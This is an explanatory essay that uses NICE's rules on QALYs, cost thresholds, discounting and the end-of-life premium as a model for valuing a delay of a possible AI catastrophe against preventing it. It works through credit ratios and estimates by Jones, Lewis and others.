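# Life-prolonging and curative treatments in health economics as a model for valuing a delay of AI catastrophe

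## What is being counted, and what would crediting a delay mean?

Public health services use health economics, the study of how societies use limited resources to improve health, to decide which treatments to buy. Some of their rules cover how to compare a drug that gives dying patients a few more months with a treatment that cures them. People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone face a similar choice. Slowing AI development might delay the disaster without making it less likely, as the drug delays death, while other measures might remove the danger altogether. Health systems have had to make such choices with real budgets and real patients, so their rules are a reasonable place to look for guidance on AI. The analogy has limits, above all because delaying advanced AI may also delay its benefits.

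The best-documented rules come from NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

### QALYs and what they cost

The unit in these appraisals is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One year of life in full health is one QALY, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. To work out how many QALYs a treatment gives, NICE multiplies the time patients spend in each state of health by that state's utility, a number on a scale where full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Patients describe their own condition, usually on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A model then converts their answers into a utility, using the judgments of a sample of the public about how bad different states of health are.

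On this measure, four years at a utility of 0.5 equal two years in full health. This assumes that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health whether they had six months left or thirty years. NICE asks anyone who thinks the assumption fails in a particular case to provide evidence. It might fail near the end of life, if time means more to people who are dying.

The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gives over current care. Suppose patients with some illness live two years on current care at a utility of 0.6, or 1.2 QALYs. A new drug gives them three years at 0.7, or 2.1 QALYs, and costs £27,000 more per patient. The drug adds 0.9 QALYs, so its cost per QALY is £27,000 divided by 0.9, or £30,000. NICE counts only costs to the NHS and social services in this calculation, so a patient's return to work does not lower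 a drug's cost per QALY.

### The threshold and the patients who pay

Whether £30,000 is a good price for a QALY depends on what else the money would buy. The NHS has a fixed budget, so if it pays for the new drug, it pays for less of something else. The patients who would have had that other care lose health, though usually nobody can identify them.

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence…*, define the threshold by this loss, as the extra cost that makes the health system forgo one QALY elsewhere. A treatment that costs less than that per QALY adds more health than it displaces. Claxton and colleagues compared spending across local NHS purchasers with death rates from the diseases concerned, then linked deaths to QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY for spending in 2008. At that rate, the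 £27,000 in the example would have given other patients about 2.1 QALYs, more than twice what the drug delivers. The health department has used a similar value, £15,000, in its impact assessments, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex called an earlier version of the work an excellent attempt at a difficult question but opposed its recommendation that NICE lower its threshold to match.

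In practice the threshold, the highest cost per QALY that a health system normally accepts, has always been higher in England. NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 from 2004, according to the University of York's *Introducing ‘more patient reality’ into NHS spending decisions*. On 1 December 2025, as Britain struck a trade deal with the United States, NICE announced a rise to £25,000–£35,000, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE has since written the new range into its manual for technology appraisals, and expects it to let through three to five more medicines a year on top of about 70. The government made the decision, and NICE said the aim was to support "the life sciences sector and broader economy". This industrial aim has no bearing on how much health other patients lose when money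 is spent on a new drug instead of on their care, and NICE still tells its committees to consider that loss.

The range is not a cut-off. Below £25,000 per QALY, NICE's committees normally base their decision on the estimated cost per QALY and how far they trust it. Above that, they also consider health inequalities and benefits the QALY misses, and above £35,000 they want an increasingly strong case. They also see each result expressed as a net health benefit, which is the QALYs a treatment gives minus the QALYs its cost would have bought elsewhere. The drug in the example gives 0.9 QALYs and costs £27,000. If a QALY elsewhere costs £25,000, the drug displaces 1.08 QALYs, a net loss of 0.18. If it costs £35,000, the drug displaces 0.77, a net gain of 0.13. Whether the drug improves the population's health therefore depends on the cost of a QALY elsewhere, which economists still dispute.

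Valuing short extensions of life generously leaves less for other people. Between 2009 and 2011, NICE recommended a group of drugs under a special rule for patients near the end of life. *NICE's new methods* estimates that those drugs gave patients with late-stage cancer 12,401 QALYs a year, and that the same money would have given other NHS patients between 18,330 and 27,496.

### Discounting

Health that arrives later counts for less. NICE (2022) gives the usual reason, which is that people generally prefer good things sooner. In its standard analysis, NICE discounts both costs and health at 3.5% a year. A QALY one year from now counts as 1/1.035, a QALY two years from now as 1/1.035², and so on. A QALY ten years from now counts for 0.71, and one twenty years from now for about half.

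Discounting has a large effect over a long life. Forty years in full health are 40 QALYs undiscounted, but 22.1 if the first year counts in full and each later year is discounted at 3.5%. NICE took that rate from the Treasury's recommendation for discounting costs and applied it to health as well. *NICE's Discounting Review* (O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe, 2021) examines a review in which NICE considered a lower standard rate. The pharmaceutical industry's trade body, ABPI (2022), quotes NICE as accepting "an evidence-based case" for 1.5% while keeping 3.5% because of the wider policy implications. At 1.5%, the forty years would count for 30.4 QALYs. The choice of rate can therefore change the value of a cure by more than a third, though it barely affects the value of a drug that adds three months.

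### A few more months, or a cure

A life-prolonging drug that extends a patient's remaining life from six months to nine, at a utility of 0.6, gains a quarter of a year times 0.6, or 0.15 QALYs. A cure that gives forty years in full health to a young adult who would otherwise die within days gains 22.1 QALYs after discounting, nearly 150 times as many. At the present range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the NHS would normally pay between £3,750 and £5,250 for the extension and between roughly £550,000 and £770,000 for the cure.

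Many people feel that this undervalues the drug. Three more months give someone with six months to live 50% more time, and may let them see a wedding or a birth. Crediting a short extension here means holding that its 0.15 QALYs should count for more than 0.15. A health system can do this with a QALY weight, a multiplier that makes a QALY count for more when it goes to certain patients or comes from certain treatments. QALY weights can also favour cures.

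### Postponing a catastrophe and preventing it

For AI, the counterpart of the life-prolonging drug is pure postponement, a delay that moves the date of a possible catastrophe without changing its probability. A one-in-ten chance of disaster in 2030 becomes a one-in-ten chance in 2031, and people get another year. The counterpart of a cure is prevention, which lowers the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% is partial prevention, and one that cuts it to zero is full prevention.

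The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei therefore wants to use delay as a means of prevention. In a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, which is the assumption that defines a pure postponement.

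Amodei's critics doubt that a delay of a year or two would do so much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. He thinks even that comparison is too kind to Anthropic's actual commitments (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The delays so far are short. Anthropic has put off the start of training its next leading model by at least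 six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

If the critics are right, much of the benefit of a modest slowdown is simply extra time, so the value of that time in itself matters a good deal. A delay has this value even if researchers learn nothing useful in the interval, provided that it neither raises the risk nor holds back anything valuable. Both conditions are open to dispute, and the second is a serious one.

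To make the comparison exact, the standard example assumes that 8.2 billion people with 40 healthy years left each face a 10% chance that AI kills everyone one year from now. None of these numbers is a forecast. The 40 years are a round figure for a population of mixed ages, and the one-year date keeps the arithmetic short. People in the field do take the 10% figure seriously. The Indian Express reported that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in the week of Amodei's first essay put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

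A one-year pure postponement moves the 10% chance of catastrophe from one year away to two. Full prevention removes it, and everyone lives out their 40 years. The credit ratio is the value of that postponement divided by the value of full prevention. If value rises in proportion to the amount of risk removed, a ratio of 0.2 means that a one-year delay is worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 8%. Counting life-years without weighting them gives a ratio of 1/39, about 2.6%. Each rule that health systems have tried, and each argument for giving short extensions more or less weight than this, implies its own ratio.

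Both values count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. Human extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and anyone who counts those missing lives as a loss will value prevention so highly that a one-year delay is worth very little by comparison. Health systems routinely leave such lives out. When NICE appraises a cure for a sick child, it counts the years the child gains and any effect on the child's carers, but not the lives of any children and grandchildren the child may later have.

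## How does a plain count of life-years compare a delay with a cure?

The simplest way to compare a life-prolonging drug with a cure is to add up the years each gives, without weighting them. Suppose a drug gives 100 patients three more months each, and a cure gives one patient 25 more years, all in full health. Both add 25 years in total, so someone who counts this way would pay the same for either. NICE's cost per QALY works like this unless a committee applies a QALY weight.

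A plain count gives every year the same weight, whoever gets it and however many other years come with it. The last three months of a 25-year gain count as much as another patient's entire gain of three months. The count also values uncertain gains and losses only by their average, so a 10% chance of 39 more years counts the same as 3.9 years for certain. Likewise, a 10% chance that all 8.2 billion people die counts the same as the certain death of 820 million, though only the first could end humanity.

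According to Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, a plain count of life-years matches a person's preferences only if their utility takes the form a(w)Q + b(w), where Q is the number of QALYs the person can expect and a and b depend only on wealth, w. The value of a QALY can then vary with wealth, but at any given level of wealth the thirtieth QALY must be worth as much as the first. Real people's preferences do not seem to take this form. Hammitt cites studies in which the amount people would pay for one more QALY falls as the gain gets larger, though whether a health service should follow those preferences is a separate question.

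A practical argument for the plain sum is that weighting gains by their size requires knowing who gains how much, which people often don't know. In *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, Hammitt, Morfeld and Tuomisto (2020) point out that mortality data cannot show whether a harmful exposure makes everyone die slightly earlier or makes a few people die much earlier. They say the economic value of reducing the exposure does not depend on the answer, although more information about individual risks could change it. This argument is useful for regulating air pollution, for example, but less useful for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the distribution of losses is known in that case.

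### Lives saved, or deaths postponed

Governments often count lives saved instead of life-years, but everyone who is saved still dies later. A cure at thirty moves a death to about eighty, so the cure is also a delay, though a long one. Hammitt explains that "lives saved" is a gross count, which leaves out the later deaths of people who survived the first danger. If analysts subtract those deaths and follow everyone to the end of their lives, the total is zero for any treatment.

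For a catastrophe, the number of lives saved depends on when the counting stops. The standard example has 820 million expected deaths, one year from now. If the count stops after 18 months, a one-year pure postponement has averted all 820 million, as many as full prevention. If it stops after three years, the postponement has averted none, while prevention has still averted 820 million. After fifty years neither has averted any, since everyone has died of something by then. Whatever the window, a one-year delay counts as averting either all of the deaths or none.

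The problem can also arise in a calculation that doesn't involve delay. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should fund a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the measures cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people this decade by 0.1 percentage points. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

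Their measures aim to lower the risk, and the calculation is a sound argument for doing that. But a measure that only pushed a catastrophe from 2034 to 2036 would also cut the risk "this decade", and the same calculation would value it at the same $646 billion. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley redo the calculation with life-years. They estimate that 14.6 billion life-years would be at stake for Americans, or about 44 each, and at $100,000 per QALY they get $412 billion. So the two methods differ by about a third for prevention. They differ far more for the two-year delay, because two years out of 44 would be worth only about $19 billion, far less than the measures cost.

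### The standard example

In the standard example, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies one year from now and loses 39 years of life. The expected loss is 3.9 years per person, or about 32 billion years in all, and full prevention saves all of it. A one-year pure postponement reduces the loss in the bad case from 39 years to 38. This gives each person a 10% chance of one more year, an expected gain of 0.1 year (about five weeks), or 0.82 billion years in all.

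The credit ratio is therefore 0.1 divided by 3.9, which is 1/39, or about 2.6%. Postponing the catastrophe by a year is worth as much as cutting its probability from 10% to about 9.74%.

The ratio does not depend on the 10% chance of catastrophe. People who put the danger at 1% and people who put it at 50% disagree about how much a delay is worth in total, but they should agree on how it compares with prevention. The ratio does depend on how many years people stand to lose. Someone of 75 with 12 healthy years left loses 11 if the catastrophe comes next year, so a year's delay is worth 1/11 of prevention, or 9%. For a child with 70 years left, it is worth 1/69, or 1.4%. On a plain count, then, delay is worth more relative to prevention for old people than for young people. The 40 years in the standard example are an average over old and young.

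The value of a delay grows in proportion to its length. A ten-year delay is worth 10/39 of prevention, or about 26%, as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 7.4%. A 39-year delay is worth as much as prevention, because by then everyone alive today has died of other causes. This result follows from counting only people alive today, and it will look wrong to anyone who cares whether humanity outlives them.

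Discounting raises the value of a delay relative to prevention, because the one year it adds comes soon. At NICE's standard rate of 3.5%, a one-year delay is worth 0.097 of a year per person and prevention is worth 2.11 years. The credit ratio rises to 4.6%, so the delay is worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.54%. The ratio is also higher for a more distant catastrophe, since people have fewer years left to lose when it arrives. The table shows the value of a one-year delay as a share of the value of prevention, for people who have 40 healthy years left today.

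| Catastrophe expected in | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (standard example) | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 10 years | 3.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 20 years | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% |

At a 3.5% discount rate, a one-year delay is always worth at least about 3.4% as much as prevention, even if people would live for centuries without the catastrophe, because an endless run of future years is worth less than 30 undiscounted years. Without discounting there is no such minimum, and the longer people would live, the less a one-year delay is worth compared with prevention.

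The comparison so far assumes that nobody learns how to make AI safer during the year of delay. If researchers used the year to reduce the risk by 0.26 percentage points, that reduction would add as many life-years as the delay itself. A reduction from 10% to 9% would add 0.38 of a year per person, nearly four times the 0.1 from the delay. So on a plain count, most of the case for a slowdown like the one Amodei wants depends on his claim that the time would make AI safer. If his critics are right that a year or two would achieve little, only the five weeks per person remain, before subtracting the benefits of AI that people would have to wait longer for.

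### The price of a life and of a year

Comparing a delay with its cost requires putting a price on its benefits. Regulators mostly use the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. Economists estimate VSLs by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they pay for things like smoke alarms and how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $11.8 million for 2021.

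The value of a statistical life-year is the value of a statistical life (VSL) divided by the years a person has left. Hammitt divides a VSL of $10 million by the 42.5 years that an American woman of 40 can expect to live, which gives $235,000 a year. Discounting those years at 3% reduces them to 23.1 and raises the value of each to $433,000. In 2023, Australia's Office of Impact Assessment recommended A$5.4 million for a life and A$235,000 for a life-year, according to Abelson (2025). These values make a life worth 23 life-years, close to the total for 40 years discounted at 3%.

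Governments have found it hard to choose between counting lives and counting life-years. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave older people's lives a lower value in its analysis of the Clear Skies plan for reducing air pollution. Kniesner and Viscusi's *A Tale of the Tails* describes a political firestorm that led the agency to abandon the discount. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that in September 2003 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies not to vary the value of a statistical life by age, but recommended that they consider reporting both lives and life-years. The guidance also says that regulations that extend more life-years are not necessarily better, and that agencies should use a larger value per life-year for senior citizens. A 2023 revision kept both points.

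Evidence on what older people would pay does not settle the matter. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 studies and found them split on whether older people would pay less than younger people to reduce their risk of dying. Even the studies that found a decline disagreed widely about its size. There are few direct estimates of the value of a life-year. In a scoping study for the UK government, a research group convened by the Health and Safety Executive was particularly concerned about how robust the British figure was.

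Hammitt shows that analysts can correctly value a given reduction in risk using lives, life-years or QALYs, provided they let the price vary with age. At most one of the three prices can be constant across ages, so the argument is partly about which simplification to accept. If a life is valued at $10 million, a reduction of 5 in 100,000 in the risk of dying this year is worth $500 at every age. If a life-year is valued at $235,000, the same reduction is worth $500 to a 40-year-old and about $115 to an 80-year-old. For reductions in risk that last for the rest of a person's life, the choice of which price to hold constant can change the relative value at different ages by a factor of more than ten.

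Kniesner and Viscusi prefer to use the same value of a statistical life for all ages, but they argue that it makes more sense to value the time gained when the extension is very short, as with new drugs that give terminally ill patients a little more time. This exception is sound, and it covers the case of a delay. A pure postponement moves a 10% risk of death from one year from now to two years from now, so its monetary value is a tenth of the difference between the value of a life at the earlier date and its value at the later one.

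If a life has the same value at every age, the delay has no value. (Discounting the later deaths at 3.5% makes the delay worth about 3.4% as much as prevention.) If each life-year is worth $250,000 ($10 million spread over 40 years), a life with 39 years left is worth $250,000 more than one with 38. The delay is then worth $25,000 per person and prevention $975,000, so the ratio is again 1/39.

The formula gives an odder answer when economists estimate the VSL separately for each age. In the labour-market figures that Kniesner and Viscusi use, the VSL rises by about $290,000 a year, from $6.1 million at 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. With these figures, the formula implies that a one-year postponement makes a young adult about $29,000 worse off, because the 10% risk would then fall on a more valuable life. Hammitt notes that deriving the value of a life-year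 from such a curve gives negative values wherever the curve rises. No young person would refuse the extra year for that reason. The curve follows workers' incomes over their careers, so it reflects what people can afford to pay for safety at each age as well as what they have to lose.

### Estimates for extinction and for AI

The price of a life-year does not affect the credit ratio, but the monetary value of a delay depends almost entirely on it. At NICE's current threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, with its usual discounting, the one-year delay in the standard example would be worth about £2,400 to £3,400 per person. Prevention would be worth £53,000 to £74,000. No health service could pay that much for everyone in the country, and a threshold is in any case a price for small changes to a budget.

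Donors to global health pay far less for a life-year. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, which is $10,000 a life, or very roughly 50 cents per day of life. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If it has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the world's population is rounded up to ten billion, delaying it by one day gives a billion expected days of life, worth about $0.5 billion at GiveWell's price. With the 8.2 billion people of the standard example, the delay is worth about $0.4 billion a day, or $150 billion for a year.

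This is the same calculation of life-days as before, but the price is its weak part. Fifty cents is roughly what it costs to buy a day of life through the cheapest programmes that still need money, and it is a poor guide to what a day is worth to the person who lives it. A US regulator who valued a life-year at $250,000 would put the same one-day delay at about $560 billion, more than a thousand times as much. The charity price also would not hold at this scale, because donors who repeatedly bought a day's delay for half a billion dollars would soon run out of money, and the price of the next day of life would rise. The estimate also assumes that extinction moves back a day for every day that AGI does, and it leaves out whatever good AGI might have done in the meantime.

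In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) estimated the cost of preventing extinction from any cause, rather than delaying it. He wanted to test the common belief that reducing extinction risk matters only to people who count future generations. He took 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which gives 32.5 remaining years each and 247 billion in total. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project that would reduce each year's risk by a hundredth for $1 billion a year. His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that the work compares well with marginal health spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes.

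He acknowledges that the figure is rough. He puts the yearly gain at about 330,000 life-years, and $1 billion divided by 330,000 is about $3,000 per life-year, a third of his mean. The gap may arise because he used ranges for his inputs, and the average of many uncertain ratios can be higher than the ratio of the averages. The estimate of 32.5 remaining years is too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who died young, and the average 38-year-old will live past 70.5. Using 40 years would lower the cost per life-year by about a fifth.

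These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the risk. A commenter on the post assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and that $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. That comes to $125 per life, or about $3 per life-year. Lewis and the commenter value a year of life in much the same way, but their results differ by a factor of about 3,000 because they disagree about how large the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

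Lewis's even spread of risk also makes a delay worth more relative to prevention than in the standard example, where the danger comes on a single date. If the risk is the same every year, a one-year delay gives people now alive one year free of danger, and the extra year of danger at the end of the schedule falls after they have died. For people with 40 years left, the delay is then worth about 5% of prevention without discounting, nearly twice the ratio in the standard example.

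The most developed of these estimates is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He then supposes that AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and that this risk is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

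Jones measures what people would lose in a catastrophe with a plain count of the years they have left. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million. The risk falls ten years later, when 30 of those years remain, so he cuts the value to $7.5 million. Each year of delay therefore reduces the loss by $250,000, and is worth that much to anyone the catastrophe would have killed.

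After discounting at 1% a year, the remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. People should therefore be willing to give up 1.2 years of income to remove the whole 1% risk, and 0.6 years to remove the half that can be removed. A simple approximation subtracts an allowance for how well the spending works, which here is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, and gives 40% of GDP every year for ten years. The approximation is inaccurate for a share that large, and Jones gets 15.8% when he solves the model exactly. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, and in a third of them the best policy is to spend nothing, typically because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a different welfare model and also concludes that the world invests too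 little in AI safety.

The dollar values are more doubtful than the life-year counts they are based on. A VSL comes from decisions about tiny risks, but Jones applies it to a risk of 1%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000, more than the United States produces per person in a year. In the standard example, where the risk is 10%, the same multiplication gives $1 million, which most people could not pay. Jones deals with this by making consumption more valuable as people give up more of it. The approximation leaves out both this effect and the diminishing returns to safety spending. The two contribute about equally to the fall from 40% to 15.8%.

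Jones does not ask what a delay is worth, but he runs the model with different lengths of time before the danger arrives, and his results allow a rough answer. With ten years to prepare, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year and bring the risk down to 0.67%. With twenty, they spend 10.2% a year and bring it down to 0.62%. For someone with 40 years left, the expected loss falls from 0.20 of a life-year (0.67% of 30 years) to 0.12 (0.62% of 20). The loss would have fallen to 0.13 even if the risk had stayed at 0.67%, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain in life-years comes from the later date alone. People also keep more of their income each year. Amodei expects the reverse from a slowdown. The results differ from his view mainly because only money lowers the risk in the model, and only down to a floor of 0.5%, so researchers who need time more than money gain nothing from the extra ten years.

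## What did NICE's end-of-life rule give to short extensions?

From 2009 NICE gave extra weight to QALYs from treatments that extended the lives of patients with less than about two years to live. In practice it gave a cure for the same patients the same weight, so the value of a short extension relative to a cure barely changed. The rule therefore gives little reason to value a one-year delay of an AI catastrophe at more than 1/39 of prevention.

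### From rejected drugs to a rule

In 2008 NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer because they cost too much for the health they gave. *NICE and Fair?* describes the public and political protest that followed. Professor Mike Richards then reviewed the position of patients who paid for drugs the NHS did not offer, and recommended that the Department of Health work with NICE to make such drugs available even though they would not count as cost-effective.

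Dixon, Longworth and Wailoo (2009) point out in *Assessing technologies at the end of life*, a review that NICE funded, that Richards relied on "a common perception" of what society values, without scientific evidence, and was highly selective about whose views he sought. NICE accepted this perception, and its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said when announcing the proposals that patients and the public place considerable value on treatments that may extend life when people are close to death, and that NICE should reflect that view. Later surveys have found mixed evidence that the public holds it. The rule took effect on 5 January 2009 after a five-week consultation, and NICE revised the text that July.

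### Who qualified

NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009) sets out three conditions:

- Patients had a short life expectancy, normally less than 24 months.
- There was enough evidence that the treatment extended life, normally by at least three months, compared with current NHS care.
- The treatment was for a small patient population.

The rule covered only treatments that cost more than £30,000 per QALY, since cheaper ones did not need it.

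The condition on population size changed most. NICE's original proposal set a limit of about 7,000 new patients a year. The July 2009 text gave no number but required committees to take account of all the patients covered by a drug's licensed uses. According to Barham, in *Nice numbers at 20*, NICE dropped the condition in 2016. *NICE and Fair?* says that NICE never offered an empirical or theoretical basis for any of the three conditions. That is slightly overstated for this condition, because NICE did say that it wanted to encourage companies to develop drugs for small groups of patients with incurable illnesses.

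Committees treated the rule's thresholds as guides. Barham reports that one committee applied the rule to a breast cancer drug although the patients may have had more than 24 months to live. Another accepted a drug combination for pancreatic cancer that added only 2.4 months, because average survival was about six months and the gain was proportionally large. NICE's conditions did not mention proportional gains, so this committee went further than the rule towards valuing a short extension for what it means to someone with little time left. But it only waived the three-month minimum, and did not give the 2.4 months more weight per QALY than a longer gain would have received.

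### How much extra they got

When a treatment qualified, the committee considered the effect of assuming that patients would spend the added time at the full quality of life of a healthy person of the same age. It also worked out how much extra weight the QALYs would need for the treatment's cost per QALY to fall within the normal range.

The drug in the earlier example adds three months at a utility of 0.6, or 0.15 QALYs. If it costs £7,500, its cost per QALY is £50,000, well above the old limit of £30,000. If the three months count at full health, with a utility of 1, the gain becomes 0.25 QALYs and the cost per QALY falls to £30,000. After this first adjustment, the drug needs no further weight.

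NICE did not fix a weight in advance, but *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* reports that a threshold of £50,000 per QALY emerged over time for treatments that qualified. This implies a weight of about 1.7 relative to the usual upper limit of £30,000, or 2.5 relative to £20,000, the bottom of the usual range. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* reports that Longson and Littlejohns also found a weight of about 1.7 when they reviewed the early decisions. Barham found that committees sometimes went above £50,000, but companies' confidential discounts make the true limit hard to determine.

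NICE described the extra credit as a weight on the QALYs gained, although many people thought of it as a higher threshold. Dixon and colleagues explain that the threshold reflects what other patients lose when a new drug is funded, and that this loss is no smaller when the drug treats someone who is dying. Anyone who wants to pay more therefore has to claim that the dying patient's gain is worth more.

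Dixon and colleagues see two possible reasons to give extra weight to health gains at the end of life. Society might care more about gains for dying patients, which is a question of public values and ethics. Or the usual methods might undercount what patients gain, because time becomes more precious to people who have little of it. If so, when researchers ask people how much life they would give up for better health, people should give up a smaller share of a short life than of a long one. This would raise the utility of poor health when it lasts only a short time.

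The 17 studies that Dixon and colleagues found were mostly small and disagreed with one another. Where the utility was higher for short periods, the difference was typically less than 0.03. One study outside their main group used the EQ-5D's health states and found that people gave a state a higher utility when it lasted a month than when it lasted ten years, by about 0.05 for mild states and 0.15 for severe ones. In another, terminally ill patients who were still alive after six months rated their own health 0.08 higher than at the start, though they may have been recovering.

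None of these gaps is big enough to justify the weight of 1.7, which raises the value of the added months by about 70%. For a patient with a utility of 0.6, an increase of 0.03 raises that value by 5%, and an increase of 0.15 raises it by 25%. Most of the extra credit therefore has to be justified by society's values.

### How often NICE used the rule, and what it cost

Committees applied the rule in 76 of 389 appraisals between 2009 and 2018, or about one in five, by Barham's count. Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson's *Understanding the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Severity Premium* found that the rule applied in 46 of 138 decisions, or a third, across 132 appraisals from 2020 to 2022. Dropping the limit on population size and a growing supply of new cancer drugs may each have contributed to the increase. The rule's conditions don't mention cancer, but *NICE and Fair?* reports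 that by the time of its review NICE had used the rule only for cancer drugs. NICE has since replaced the rule with weights for the severity of an illness.

The money came from other patients' care, and those patients lost more QALYs than the cancer patients gained. The figures in *NICE's new methods* imply that the drugs NICE recommended under the rule between 2009 and 2011 cost about £550 million a year, or about £44,000 for each QALY that the cancer patients gained. They also imply a net loss of about 5,900 QALYs a year if a QALY elsewhere costs £30,000, and about 15,100 if it costs £20,000. To make up for the loss, society would have to value the cancer patients' QALYs at 1.5 times other patients' QALYs in the first case, or 2.2 times in the second.

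At Claxton and colleagues' lower estimate of £12,936 per QALY, the same money would have bought about 42,500 QALYs, and the cancer patients' QALYs would need a weight of 3.4 to equal them in value.

Collins and Latimer argued in the BMJ in 2013 that the rule reduces other patients' health. Catchpole (2013), in *Analysis of the impact of extending end of life treatments*, replied for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body that their estimates rest on "several highly simplistic assumptions". His published letter discusses only one of these, their reading of surveys on whether the public wants to favour dying patients. If he is right about the surveys, the extra weight the rule gives to dying patients' QALYs may be fair, but other patients still lose just as many QALYs.

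### What happened when the treatment might be a cure

NICE set a minimum for the extension of life but no maximum, so a drug that gave patients 30 extra years met the condition just as one that gave them three months did. NICE probably did not have cures in mind, since its document concerns treatments for "incurable illnesses". Companies later developed CAR T-cell therapies, in which doctors collect a patient's own immune cells, modify them to attack the cancer and put them back. These therapies appear to cure some patients who would otherwise die within months.

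One of them is axicabtagene ciloleucel, sold as Yescarta, for adults whose lymphoma has resisted at least two earlier treatments. BioPharma-Reporter's *Gilead’s Yescarta set to become England’s first routinely available personalized immunotherapy* (2023) gives the manufacturer's estimate of median survival on the alternative, further chemotherapy, as about 6.4 months. Of NHS patients given the therapy, 45% were alive after three years. NICE's *Committee discussion* of the therapy records that the company modelled some patients as cured, with the same death rate as the general population. The committee accepted this and concluded that the therapy met the end-of-life conditions. It put the most plausible cost below £50,000 per QALY, which was acceptable because the rule applied, and NICE recommended the therapy for routine use.

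That cost per QALY was an average over everyone treated. It gave the same weight to QALYs from patients who might live for decades and from patients who relapsed and gained only months. Since the typical patient was about 60, the long-term survivors must account for most of the QALYs. So the rule's extra credit went mainly to years that would not normally be called the end of life.

The rule has the same effect on the two treatments used as examples earlier, an extension that adds 0.15 QALYs and a cure that adds 22.1. If both are for patients who qualify, raising the limit from £30,000 to £50,000 per QALY increases the most the NHS would pay from £4,500 to £7,500 for the extension and from £663,000 to £1,105,000 for the cure. The increase is £3,000 for the extension and £442,000 for the cure, and the cure is worth about 147 times as much as the extension under either limit.

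The assumption of full quality of life favours the extension a little. It raises the extension's value from 0.15 to 0.25 QALYs and leaves the cure's at 22.1, because the cured patient is already in full health. The cure is then worth 88 times as much as the extension. The assumption makes no difference in the standard example, where everyone is in full health throughout.

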